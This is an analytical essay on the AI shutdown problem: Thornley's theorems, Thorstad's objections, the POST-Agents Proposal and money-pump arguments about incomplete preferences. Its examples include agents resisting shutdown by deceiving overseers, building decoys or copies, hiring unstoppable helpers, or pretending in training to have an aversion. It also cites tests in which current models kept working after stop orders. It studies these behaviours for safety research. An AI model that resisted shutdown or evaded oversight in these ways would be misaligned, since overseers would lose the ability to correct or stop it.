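Thornley sees no reason to think that gaps have a maximum size. That seems logically right, since an infinite set of utility functions can represent a global gap. But familiar human examples support only local gaps, and an agent that balances conflicting criteria has no obvious reason to develop global ones. Developers would probably have to create a global gap deliberately, as Thornley proposes to do with POST, under which the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

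### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts most of the First Theorem's assumptions for the sake of argument, but he objects that it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but once he tells it to drop something, it prefers to drop it. An artificial agent could likewise prefer to keep running, but come to prefer shutting down once someone asked it to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's set-up, in which a person may request a shutdown, and argues that the request can change the agent's preferences in two ways.

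A shutdown request can change what the agent believes, because it is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and values shutting down at 0. It prefers to continue as long as it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%. If the request raises its estimate from 0.1% to 5%, it prefers to shut down. Thornley's assumptions can all still hold, but the First Theorem now implies that the agent will try to cause its own shutdown.

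The request to stop also becomes part of the history that the agent evaluates. An agent that respects people's wishes may generally not care whether it has touched a button, but still object to disabling one after someone has asked it to stop. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the proof of the First Theorem no longer applies.

Both replies depend on what the agent values. In the numerical example, an agent that didn't mind the catastrophe would keep running no matter what it learned about the risk. Soares and colleagues give a similar example, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but it is uncertain how. It would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them. Thorstad recognises this. He argues that someone who uses the theorem to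 predict catastrophe has to show that agents will care very little about human preferences, even when people state them emphatically. Showing that it is hard to get agents to do everything we want is not enough, because an agent could often disobey people without seriously harming them, as his dog does.

Thorstad's objection also has a problem with timing. A shutdown request can change an agent's preferences only if people get to make it. Until then, the agent still has the preferences that Thornley describes. If it would rather keep running, it may have a reason to hide whatever would lead people to ask. An agent that cared about people's wishes might instead want to hear the request, an idea developed in a model called the off-switch game. So the objection is stronger for agents that already care about people's wishes than for agents that only obey orders they have received.

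### Whether developers can train an aversion to manipulation

The First Theorem would not apply to an agent that intrinsically disliked manipulating its shutdown button. Thornley thinks developers should try to train this aversion, but he doubts they could rely on it.

The aversion might be too narrow. Developers could reward an agent for not blocking a person's access to the button until it lets people press the button every time. The agent may have learned never to interfere with shutdown, or only to avoid the ways of blocking the button that it tried during training. It could still mislead people about its behaviour, ask another agent to block the button, build a decoy, or create a copy of itself that ignores the button. Developers can train against each method they think of, but no simple formula covers every method. Soares and colleagues add that penalties for deception can lead an agent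 to search for ways of influencing people that don't fit the penalty's definition of deception.

The aversion might also be too weak. An agent could leave the button alone throughout training because it had little to gain from touching it, and then meet a far larger opportunity after release. The agent that weighed deference against its task behaves like this, since it complies whenever *g* is below 1/9 and always resists when *g* is above 9. The Third Theorem makes this worry more serious, because patient agents will sometimes make large sacrifices to influence shutdown, and these may include acting against an aversion.

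Developers would also have trouble checking what the agent had learned. Thornley gives several possibilities that look alike in training. The agent may believe that manipulation doesn't work, and could later discover that it does. It may treat its aversion to manipulation as an obstacle to its goals, much as people sometimes treat a fear of heights. Or it may understand that it is in training and pretend to have the aversion so that developers don't give it a real one.

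Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He is also more confident that training carries over to new situations. He criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training does not constrain the goals an agent pursues in situations it has never encountered. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

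This seems right about snakes, and it is a good reason to reject that assumption. It is less reassuring about manipulation, because a selective report to an overseer may not be as obvious a case of manipulation as the albino snake is of theft. Good generalisation also doesn't guarantee that the aversion is strong enough, since a person can understand that an act is theft and still commit it for a large enough reward.

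Tests of current models provide some support for both sides. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, models complied most often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the models' changes. In the recorded conversations with developers, models failed to comply with 0.3% of these cancellations but 2.7% of plain orders to stop. This fits Thornley's account, since a model has little to gain by finishing work that nobody will use, but it also fits Thorstad's claim that a request changes what an agent believes. When models did not comply, they said that the task came first in 12% to 26% of cases, depending on the setting, though these explanations may not be the real reasons they carried on. All the tests involved ordinary computer work, so they provide little evidence about what a model would do if it had much more to gain.

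Thorstad and Thornley also disagree about what has to be proved. Thorstad asks whether the theorems make a catastrophe likely, and he is right that they don't without further assumptions about what agents value. Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't interfere, and nobody can yet rule out that its aversion to interfering is too narrow or too weak. The objection also leaves the Second Theorem intact. A request may lead an agent to prefer shutting down to carrying on, but an agent with complete preferences will still usually prefer one or the other. Its safety then depends on whether its respect for people outweighs everything it could gain by resisting.

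## Having no preference about when shutdown comes

If an agent would rather shut down late than early, its safety depends on something else outweighing that preference. Thornley proposes training agents to have no such preference. He first called the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, then renamed it the POST-Agents Proposal because people misunderstood incomplete preferences and the old name invited bad jokes. He offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an agent that always does what people want and to give it a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

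POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. It has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories that end at the same time.
2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories that end at different times.

A trajectory's length is how long the agent runs before shutdown, and never receiving a shutdown order counts as a separate length. An agent that works to increase its user's bank balance might prefer making $2 before a noon shutdown to making only $1 by then. If it satisfies POST, it has no preference between making $1 before a noon shutdown and making $1 million before an evening shutdown.

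Thornley thinks developers can train agents to lack a preference about when shutdown comes, because this lack of preference is simple and, unlike an aversion to resisting shutdown, doesn't depend on what people want. He defines a lack of preference as random choice, so developers need an agent that chooses at random between trajectory lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains this with DReST, a reward function that gives less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Developers also don't have to get the agent's goals right first, since Thornley argues that people could shut down even a POST-agent that cared only about making paperclips.

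### From trajectories to lotteries

POST concerns preferences between trajectories, but a deployed agent chooses between lotteries. If an agent saw resisting and complying as a simple choice between a late shutdown and an early one, under POST it would choose at random and so would sometimes resist.

Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces that choice. Its resistance might fail, and the operator might never press the button, so early and late shutdown are both possible whatever it does. He calls two lotteries same-length if they give some probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 99% chance of early shutdown and a 1% chance of late shutdown is same-length with one that reverses those probabilities. He argues that a competent agent won't assign any length a probability of zero, because an agent that did could never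 raise that probability by updating on evidence in the standard way, and it would accept ruinous bets against that length.

This claim is about ideal reasoners, and a neural network may not reason ideally. A model that had copied itself to another server might treat early shutdown as impossible rather than unlikely. It would then be comparing lotteries with different sets of possible lengths, and it could resist at random. The argument therefore depends on the agent never being certain that its resistance will work.

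The condition Thornley wants for lotteries is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries, or POSL. He thinks developers can train it by the same method as POST. He also derives it from POST and three further conditions:

- **Negative Dominance.** If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- **Acyclicity.** The agent's preferences never run in a circle.
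- **Non-Arbitrariness.** If the agent has a preference between any two lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it also has preferences in the clearest cases. That is, for some threshold below 100%, it prefers one option to another whenever the first has at least that chance of giving a preferred trajectory and no chance of giving a dispreferred one.

Suppose two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common. By POST, the agent doesn't prefer any trajectory of one to any trajectory of the other, so by Negative Dominance it has no preference between the lotteries.

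Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder to handle. Thornley considers six options whose results depend on which of three equally likely states the world is in. Each entry below gives the money the agent makes and whether its trajectory is short or long.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| **B** | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
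| **C** | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| **D** | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| **E** | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| **F** | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Option A gives a better short trajectory than B in two of the three states, and in the other state their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. If a two-thirds chance is enough to make this a clear case, the agent prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. These preferences form a circle, so an agent that satisfies Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness can't have any preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths. If the threshold is higher, a longer circle with more states gives the same result.

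Acyclicity is hard to fault, and developers can train an agent not to choose in circles. Negative Dominance is more contentious than it looks. The ice cream customer with two utility functions violated it by preferring a coin toss between pistachio and mint choc chip to vanilla, despite preferring neither flavour to vanilla. Non-Arbitrariness seems the weakest as a prediction, because a trained model's preferences could easily be patchy. But if developers can train POSL directly, its failure would damage the derivation more than the proposal.

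### Refusing to pay for a different shutdown time

The next condition is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Thornley explains it with a shop that gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel towards any flavour the customer names. A customer who has no preference between the flavours will keep the dollar. In general, an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes prefers not to give up something it values to make some of them more likely.

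He expects competent agents to satisfy this condition without special training. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two identical cups of coffee. If it bribes the barista to hand it the one on the right, it wastes its user's money, and ordinary training will discourage that.

Together with POSL, this condition implies Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times. More exactly, the agent chooses one same-length lottery over another if the first is at least as good given each possible length and better given at least one. In his earlier essay, Thornley described a similar rule, Timestep Dominance, which compared the agent's expected total utility given shutdown at each moment.

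Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late. If the agent complies, shutdown comes early with probability 0.9 and late with probability 0.1. Resisting reverses these probabilities and uses up resources worth 1.

| | Value if early | Value if late | Expected utility | Sum of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 10 | 20 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 | 30 |
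| **Resist** | 9 | 19 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 | 28 |

An agent that maximises expected utility resists shutdown, but a neutral agent complies, because resisting makes it worse off by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late. In return, resisting offers only a better chance of a late shutdown, which the neutral agent doesn't care about.

Any loss from resisting shutdown, however small, deters the neutral agent, whereas the ordinary maximiser would keep resisting until the loss reached 8. For the same reason, a neutral agent won't accept a loss to cause shutdown.

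To show that the agent never resists, Thornley needs two more assumptions. One is a version of maximality on which the agent chooses at random among permitted options. The other, Resisting Shutdown is Costly, is mainly about the agent's situation. It holds if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of complying that is at least as good given each length and better given some length. He thinks this is almost always true, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

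### Weighing one length against another

Neutrality often doesn't settle how an agent should do its ordinary work. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or invest today and earn $3 tomorrow. Investing is worse if shutdown comes tonight and better if it comes later, so neither option is at least as good as the other in both cases. An agent that chose at random in such situations would invest poorly.

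He therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each length *l*, let *u*ₗ be a utility function for trajectories of that length, and let *X*ₗ be what lottery *X* offers if the agent's trajectory has length *l*. Given two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

Σₗ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ) > Σₗ *u*ₗ(*Y*ₗ).

An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out. In the shutdown example, the agent compares 30 with 28 and complies. In the investment example, it compares 0 + 3 with 1 + 1 and invests.

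The sums make sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing at every trajectory length. Thornley sets a common scale with a device he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If we want an extra dollar to count equally in short and long trajectories, we train the agent to be indifferent between two gambles, each with an even chance of a short or long trajectory. In one, the agent makes a dollar only if its trajectory is short, and in the other only if it is long. Choosing randomly between them isn't enough to show indifference, because random choice could come from a preferential gap. The agent must also reliably choose whichever gamble we improve slightly.

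The proof needs three more assumptions. The agent must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility when it compares lotteries of a single length. Its preferences must be transitive. And when two lotteries give each length the same probability, mixing the same third lottery into both must not change whether the agent is indifferent between them. Thornley thinks competent agents will have these properties by default.

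The investment example shows how the proof works. Write each option as a pair, with the agent's utility if shutdown comes early and then its utility if it comes late:

1. Investing gives (0, 3). By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to an even chance of each length with utilities (0, 2.5), which is no better given early shutdown and worse given late.
2. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent doesn't mind if we take 1.2 from the late utility and add it to the early one, which gives (1.2, 1.3). The general proof makes such transfers in small steps.
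3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (1.2, 1.3) to taking the dollar today, which gives (1, 1).
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar today.

We can make this kind of chain whenever one option has the higher sum. The real probabilities of early and late shutdown don't affect the result, because Neutrality lets us replace them with equal ones in the first step.

That doesn't force the agent to plan as if every shutdown time were equally likely. If we want it to treat early shutdown as half as likely as late, we set the scale so that a dollar in a short trajectory counts for as much as 50 cents in a long one. Rescaling can't change the result of the shutdown example, because resisting is worse there given either length. Thornley compares a Neutrality+ agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance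 were small, the person would save and make plans but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive. The agent doesn't need any false beliefs, since it can know that resisting would work and still not care.

The Ramsey Yardstick is probably the most laborious part to train. Thornley proves that, given his other assumptions, one pair of gambles is enough to fix the scale between two lengths. But an agent that could shut down at any of a thousand moments would need at least 999 such pairs, unless it generalised from fewer.

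### What a set of utility functions can't capture

The earlier example of a global gap involved an agent that could shut down only at noon or in the evening. Each utility function in its set added a different constant to evening trajectories, and the set covered every possible constant. To express POST for any number of lengths, we give each length *l* its own constant *c*ₗ and add it to a basic utility function *u* for trajectories of that length. The set contains one function for every possible choice of constants.

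For two lotteries *X* and *Y*, the difference in expected utility under one of these functions is

E(*X*, *u*) − E(*Y*, *u*) + Σₗ *c*ₗ[P(*l* | *X*) − P(*l* | *Y*)].

If the lotteries give some length different probabilities, we can make this total as high or as low as we like by changing that length's constant. The functions then rank the lotteries differently, so an agent that follows only unanimous rankings has a preferential gap between them. Such an agent can rank two lotteries only when they give every length the same probability.

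Resisting shutdown changes those probabilities, so unanimity doesn't rule it out. The agent has to comply because of the ban on costly shifts. This matters for gaps that arise by accident from conflicting values. In an ensemble of reward models, one model might score an evening shutdown 1,000 points above a noon shutdown, while another does the reverse. By the first model's scores, making an evening shutdown more likely would be well worth losing 1 point. The ice cream wheel case is convincing for someone who doesn't care which flavour they get, but much less so for a committee whose members care a lot and disagree.

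Neutrality+ can even rank one option above another when every utility function in the set ranks them the other way. Suppose shutdown comes early with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does. The first option is worth 10 if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late, and the second is worth 9 and 22. Their expected utilities are 11 and 10.3, and since both options give each length the same probability, every function in the set ranks the first higher. With equal scales, Neutrality+ compares the sums, 30 and 31, and ranks the second higher. Using a different set of functions would not solve this problem, because any ranking based on unanimity satisfies the independence axiom, and Thornley shows that neutral agents violate it.

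He also remarks that POST-agents have complete preferences in deployment, even though the proposal began with incomplete ones. Under Neutrality+, the agent ranks any two same-length lotteries on a single scale, and he expects a deployed agent to face no other kind of choice. Developers use choices between different lengths in training to produce the preferential gaps. The agent still has no preference between a guaranteed early shutdown and a guaranteed late one, but in deployment nobody can guarantee either. People would see an agent that consistently maximises a quantity that leaves out the chances of early and late shutdown.

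### Resistance that costs nothing

If resisting used no resources in the shutdown example, both options would add up to 30, and the agent would choose between them at random. Such cases should be rare, since almost any deliberate act uses some resources. A more realistic worry is an agent that prevents shutdown while doing something useful. Thornley imagines a paperclip maker that builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. It loses nothing by building there, and Neutrality gives it no reason to build elsewhere. He suggests giving people several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

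An agent might also take its own survival as evidence of its power. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent that complies makes one paperclip if shutdown comes early and three if it comes late. If it resists, it makes none before an early shutdown, but if it keeps running, it concludes that it must be powerful and expects to make ten. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, but Neutrality+ with equal scales favours resisting by 10 to 4.

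Thornley has several replies. If the agent complied and was still running, that would also be good news, because it would suggest that people approve of the agent's work, and he expects this to matter more. Surviving after barely trying to resist would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In his example, that effort raises its chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. The problem also seems self-limiting, because survival is strong evidence of power only if the agent expected its resistance to fail.

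Thornley suggests that people could also discourage resistance by training agents to be averse to it, or by pledging to stop trading with any agent they catch resisting. To deter an ordinary maximiser, the aversion must be strong enough to outweigh everything the agent could gain by staying on. A weak aversion is usually enough to deter a neutral agent, as long as it applies to the method of resistance the agent is considering.

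### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found that an agent whose payoff they had corrected to make it indifferent about shutdown might build an arm to press its own shutdown button after bad news. Neutral agents have similar incentives. In Thornley's version, an agent makes $2 in its first two periods of work. During the first period, it sees a coin toss that determines what a third period would be worth. If the coin lands badly, the agent works the third period and makes nothing more. If it lands well, the third period is worth $3, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut the agent down first.

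Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands well, cutting the probability of early shutdown in that case to 20%. If shutdown comes early, the agent has made $2 with or without the robot. If it comes late, the agent's expected total is $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it. The robot raises this expected total by making a late shutdown more likely to coincide with a good toss, without changing any payoff. If the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it.

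The agent has this incentive only before it sees the toss. After a good toss, resisting would leave it with less given either length, so a neutral agent wouldn't resist. To manage the news, it has to commit itself or another machine in advance, and Thornley points out that this also uses resources. If the robot costs $1, the sum is $4.50 without it and $3.33 with it, so a Neutrality+ agent doesn't build it. With these figures, any cost above about 42 cents is enough to deter the agent.

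If a commitment takes few enough resources to be worth making, he expects the agent to make it openly, because it won't spend more to hide what it is doing from people who might shut it down. If it could build the robot secretly for $1 or openly for 50 cents, it would build it openly, even if that made immediate shutdown 99% likely.

His last reply is less comforting. He thinks agents that can commit themselves easily and quietly will mostly arrange to shut themselves down at once unless they receive the very best news. He calls this fairly benign, and for safety it probably is. But an agent that switched itself off after every decent result would be nearly useless, so people would still need to keep such commitments hard to make.

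### Helpers that are not neutral

Agents that create or hire other agents pose a more serious difficulty, because Neutrality covers only an agent's own shutdown. Suppose an agent can give part of its work to one of two helpers. The first stops when told to, and leads to results worth 10 if the original agent shuts down early and 20 if it shuts down late. Nobody can stop the second, which leads to results worth 12 and 25 in the same two cases. Under Neutrality+, the agent prefers the unstoppable helper because its results add up to 37 rather than 30. The agent isn't giving anything up to change its own shutdown time, so neither POST nor Neutrality gives it a reason to refuse.

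Thornley concedes in an online discussion of the proposal that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create new agents. A POST-agent will create them if doing so looks good enough given every possible trajectory length.

Thornley still thinks the danger is manageable. The easiest way for an artificial agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would also be neutral. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and it would then face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wanted. He thinks people could watch for this more easily than for every possible form of shutdown resistance.

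This reply works for copies, but an agent doesn't have to train a helper. It could pass tasks to another company's existing model, which might never have been trained in neutrality. Developers could restrict which models an agent may use or require all of them to satisfy POST, but both measures rely on something other than the agent's own preferences.

### The cost in performance

A neutral agent can invest for the long term, but it may be reckless about provoking its own shutdown. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards, and the chance of that is 99% if it works but only 1% if it steals. The user can expect $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals. But the agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late.

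Thorstad thinks this way of choosing gives POST too great a drawback. He compares it to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you'll go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you'll be better off if you've kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay $10 to protect their car, making a smashed windscreen much more likely. He replies that the reasoning fails for the driver because they would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the $10 and have a broken one. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one. This shows that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint that longer trajectories are often better for us.

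Thorstad uses a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins, to show how large the loss can be. The game has two coins and lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three moves. A standard agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. An agent trained with DReST presses it only some of the time, even if the longer game offers far more coins. If the short game yields one coin, the long one yields *n*, and the agent plays each half the time, it averages (*n* + 1)/2 coins instead of *n*. As *n* grows, the average number of coins it forgoes grows without limit, though it still averages more than half of *n*.

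In this game the agent directly chooses how long it runs. Thornley doesn't expect that to happen in deployment, where a Neutrality+ agent would compare sums rather than pick a length at random. So the gridworld probably isn't a good guide to how a deployed agent would lose value. The theft is a better guide because the loss comes from the agent's ordinary conduct. The loss is easier to accept when the agent just doesn't give anything up for a longer run, since people can leave it on if they want it to keep working.

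Thornley replies that people can shut down the agent that commits the theft and retrain it. If they make it dislike breaking the law, so that it values the theft at 0 instead of 2, it will choose to work. He thinks developers could remove the bad effects of recklessness this way, one at a time, as long as the agent satisfies POST from the start. That seems reasonable for petty theft, but it is a weaker defence against reckless acts that nobody notices or that do irreversible damage the first time.

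The fixed scale also prevents the agent from adapting when the chance of early shutdown changes. Suppose developers set the scale so that the agent plans as if early shutdown had a 1% chance, and its operator then announces that early shutdown is almost certain. A sensible assistant would stop making long-term investments and finish what it could, but a Neutrality+ agent would keep investing because it ignores the new probability. Thornley counts it as an advantage over Armstrong's approach that his agents needn't behave as if early shutdown were impossible, but the fixed scale still limits how well they prepare for it.

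The agent can still take care to avoid other things that could stop it, such as accidents. Thornley suggests defining shutdown narrowly, as the receipt of a particular signal. Under this definition, being wrecked by a car makes a rubbish-collecting robot's trajectory worse but not shorter. In his example, the robot can cross a busy road at once or wait. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of doing work worth 4 or being wrecked and doing none. If it waits, it will certainly do work worth 3. The shutdown signal will arrive at the same time either way, so the robot compares an expected value of 2 with a certain 3 and waits.

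### What the proposal leaves out

POST falls short of corrigibility because Thornley aims only for agents that allow shutdown. Corrigibility also includes repairing safety measures, being honest with programmers and accepting modification.

Neutrality discourages the agent from repairing a broken shutdown button. Suppose the button breaks, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 90% to 10%, and fixing it would reduce the value of the agent's work by 1. If the agent leaves the button broken, its work is worth 10 if shutdown comes early and 20 if late. If it fixes the button, its work is worth 9 or 19. The totals are 30 and 28, as they were when the agent chose not to resist shutdown, so it chooses not to restore people's control. Developers would have to reward repairs separately, so that the agent valued a working button for its own sake no matter when shutdown came.

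POST doesn't make an agent honest either. A neutral agent won't give anything up to deceive people into leaving it on, but it may deceive them for other reasons. For example, it might hide a project from someone who would cancel it but leave the agent running. If people always shut the agent down when they discovered such a project, the agent would have much less reason to hide anything. But overseers may not want to shut down a useful system over every dispute.

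Modification is perhaps the most important omission, because Thornley's answer to recklessness depends on retraining. The agent's lack of preference about shutdown helps if people shut it down before changing it. But developers may also want to update it while it is running. That would change what it achieves without changing when it shuts down, and a neutral agent can have strong preferences about what it achieves.

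## Whether agents with gaps can be exploited or will fill them in

Preferential gaps can keep an agent safe only if they last. The usual argument that they won't last starts with a series of trades that leaves an agent with gaps worse off than it needed to be. If capable agents avoid such losses, and can avoid them only by having complete preferences, then a proposal like Thornley's relies on gaps that capable agents won't have.

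### The basic money pump

Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. The best-known example uses circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who prefers a full professorship to a better-paid associate one, the associate post to an even better-paid assistant one, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic is back on the original contract and $60 poorer.

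The ice cream customer's preferences aren't circular, but two trades can still leave them worse off. The customer prefers mint choc chip (A+) to plain mint (A) and can't compare pistachio (B) with either. They start with A+, and the shop offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A. They have no preference against either swap, so they may accept both and end up with plain mint when they could have kept the mint choc chip.

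The pump wouldn't work on a customer who was indifferent between A+ and B, because they would prefer B to A and refuse the second swap.

This pump is an unreliable way to make money, though. Gustafsson distinguishes forcing pumps, in which the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step, from non-forcing ones, in which the agent may go along but could stop. This one is non-forcing, so the customer might stop at pistachio, and the shop would then have swapped one flavour for another without gaining anything.

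### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that rational preferences must be complete, and he builds a pump that forces a loss. He first asks where the customer in the basic pump went wrong:

1. It is irrational to end up knowingly with A when one could have kept A+, so the two swaps together are irrational.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
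3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get from that point on. By the second swap A+ is gone, and the customer has no preference between B and A, so that swap isn't irrational.
4. The first swap must therefore be the irrational one.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually goes on to do. So the first swap is irrational even for a customer who would have stopped at pistachio.

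He calls the third premise Decision-Tree Separability. The conclusion is a rule of precaution, roughly that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if choices that aren't irrational could then lead to something worse than that option but not to anything better.

Precaution protects the customer from the basic money pump, but the shop can exploit that precaution with a longer one. Suppose the customer holds plain mint, and their gap between mint and pistachio is wide enough that 20 cents either way doesn't close it. The shop makes up to four offers, each only if the customer declines the one before.

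| Offer | If the customer accepts | If the customer declines |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Pay 10 cents for no more offers** | Mint, less 10 cents | Offer 2 |
| **2. Pay 20 cents for no more offers** | Mint, less 20 cents | Offer 3 |
| **3. Swap mint for pistachio, free** | Pistachio | Offer 4 |
| **4. Swap mint for pistachio and pay 10 cents** | Pistachio, less 10 cents | Mint |

The customer knows all this in advance and reasons backwards. At the fourth offer they have no preference, so they might accept. Declining the third offer could therefore leave them with pistachio less 10 cents, which is worse than free pistachio, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to free pistachio. As a precaution, they would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between mint less 20 cents and pistachio, and again they might accept. So declining the first offer could cost them 20 cents instead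 of 10, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to mint less 10 cents. They accept the first offer and pay 10 cents for mint they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

The argument needs a few more assumptions. One is that if a gap between two options remains when one is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. Another is that preferences are irrational if they would lead to trouble in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

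Precaution is the hardest part to accept, because a customer who knows they would turn down the fourth offer has no reason to avoid reaching it. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule, and replies that his derivation makes no assumption about what the customer expects to do. This is true, but the derivation then depends entirely on Decision-Tree Separability. If it would be irrational for the customer to break their own rule, the second swap of the basic pump could be the mistake, and the derivation would stop at the third step. Gustafsson agrees that this objection, if successful, would block his argument.

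### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, emphasises that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. He proposes that an agent with gaps could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The customer turned down A+ when they took B, and they prefer A+ to A, so under this policy they refuse the second swap.

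Under a companion policy, the agent doesn't settle for an option if it will be able to get one it prefers. This policy helps a customer who holds plain mint and can get mint choc chip, which they prefer, only by first trading for pistachio. If they refuse the first trade, they lose nothing they already have, but they miss a gain.

Thornley derives both policies from what he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in an outcome that is better according to at least one of its utility functions and worse according to none. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

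The two policies also block the longer pump. Once the customer has turned down free pistachio, they won't pay 10 cents for it, and once they have refused to pay 10 cents to end the offers, they won't pay 20. So if they decline the first offer, they can end up only with free mint or free pistachio. Since they can get mint for free, they don't pay for it.

Gustafsson would say that such a customer is counting a sunk cost. By the second swap of the basic pump, A+ is no longer available, so it is hard to see why having once turned it down should count against A. This objection has some force as a claim about rationality but much less as a prediction about machines, and people in AI safety who cite money pumps usually want to predict that sufficiently advanced agents will have complete preferences. A machine with a memory can follow Thornley's policy whether or not its reasons for doing so are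 rationally sound, and in the basic pump the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

Resolute choice is an older way to avoid exploitation, and for Gustafsson it has the same drawback. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even if it would otherwise choose differently at a later step. AI safety researchers call an informal version of this "updatelessness". Resoluteness is demanding when preferences are circular, because the agent must refuse a trade it wants at that moment. It is much easier with a gap, because a customer who planned to stop at pistachio doesn't prefer plain mint to pistachio and so has no desire to resist.

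### Petersen's rule and what he proves about it

Petersen (2023) worked out a rule of this kind formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works like this:

1. The agent lists the plans available to it now. A plan says what the agent would do at every later choice it could reach.
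2. It discards any plan to which it prefers another available plan, and then any plan it ranks as equal to a discarded one.
3. Among the plans that are left, it picks any that was not strictly dominated earlier.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, the second half of step 2 makes no difference, and step 2 is ordinary maximality applied to whole plans. Instead of transitivity, Petersen assumes the weaker condition that no cycle of "at least as good as" rankings contains a strict preference.

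In the basic pump, the customer starts with three plans: keep A+, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and end with A. They prefer A+ to A, so they discard the third plan, and they may follow either of the other two. Suppose they swap A+ for B and then get the second offer. Step 2 allows both A and B, because the customer still can't compare them. But A was dominated by A+ at the outset, so step 3 rules it out and the customer keeps B.

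Petersen proves results for several ways of planning:

- **No foresight.** When there is no uncertainty about what each choice yields, even an agent that treats every choice as its last can't be forced into a sure loss, although it may still stumble into one.
- **Replanning at every step.** An agent that looks ahead and uses Dynamic Strong Maximality never later accepts a plan that it would have rejected at the start, and a plan that was acceptable stays acceptable while the agent follows it. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
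- **Backward induction.** An agent that predicts its own later choices gets the same protection without that restriction. Steps 1 and 2 alone would not be enough here.

Resolute agents need no separate proof, since by definition they never carry out a plan that looked worse at the start.

These theorems don't contradict Gustafsson. In Step 3, the agent considers options it can no longer have, which Decision-Tree Separability forbids. So the dispute is over that premise, which seems easy for someone designing a machine to give up. An agent with gaps can look ahead and avoid every loss it could have foreseen.

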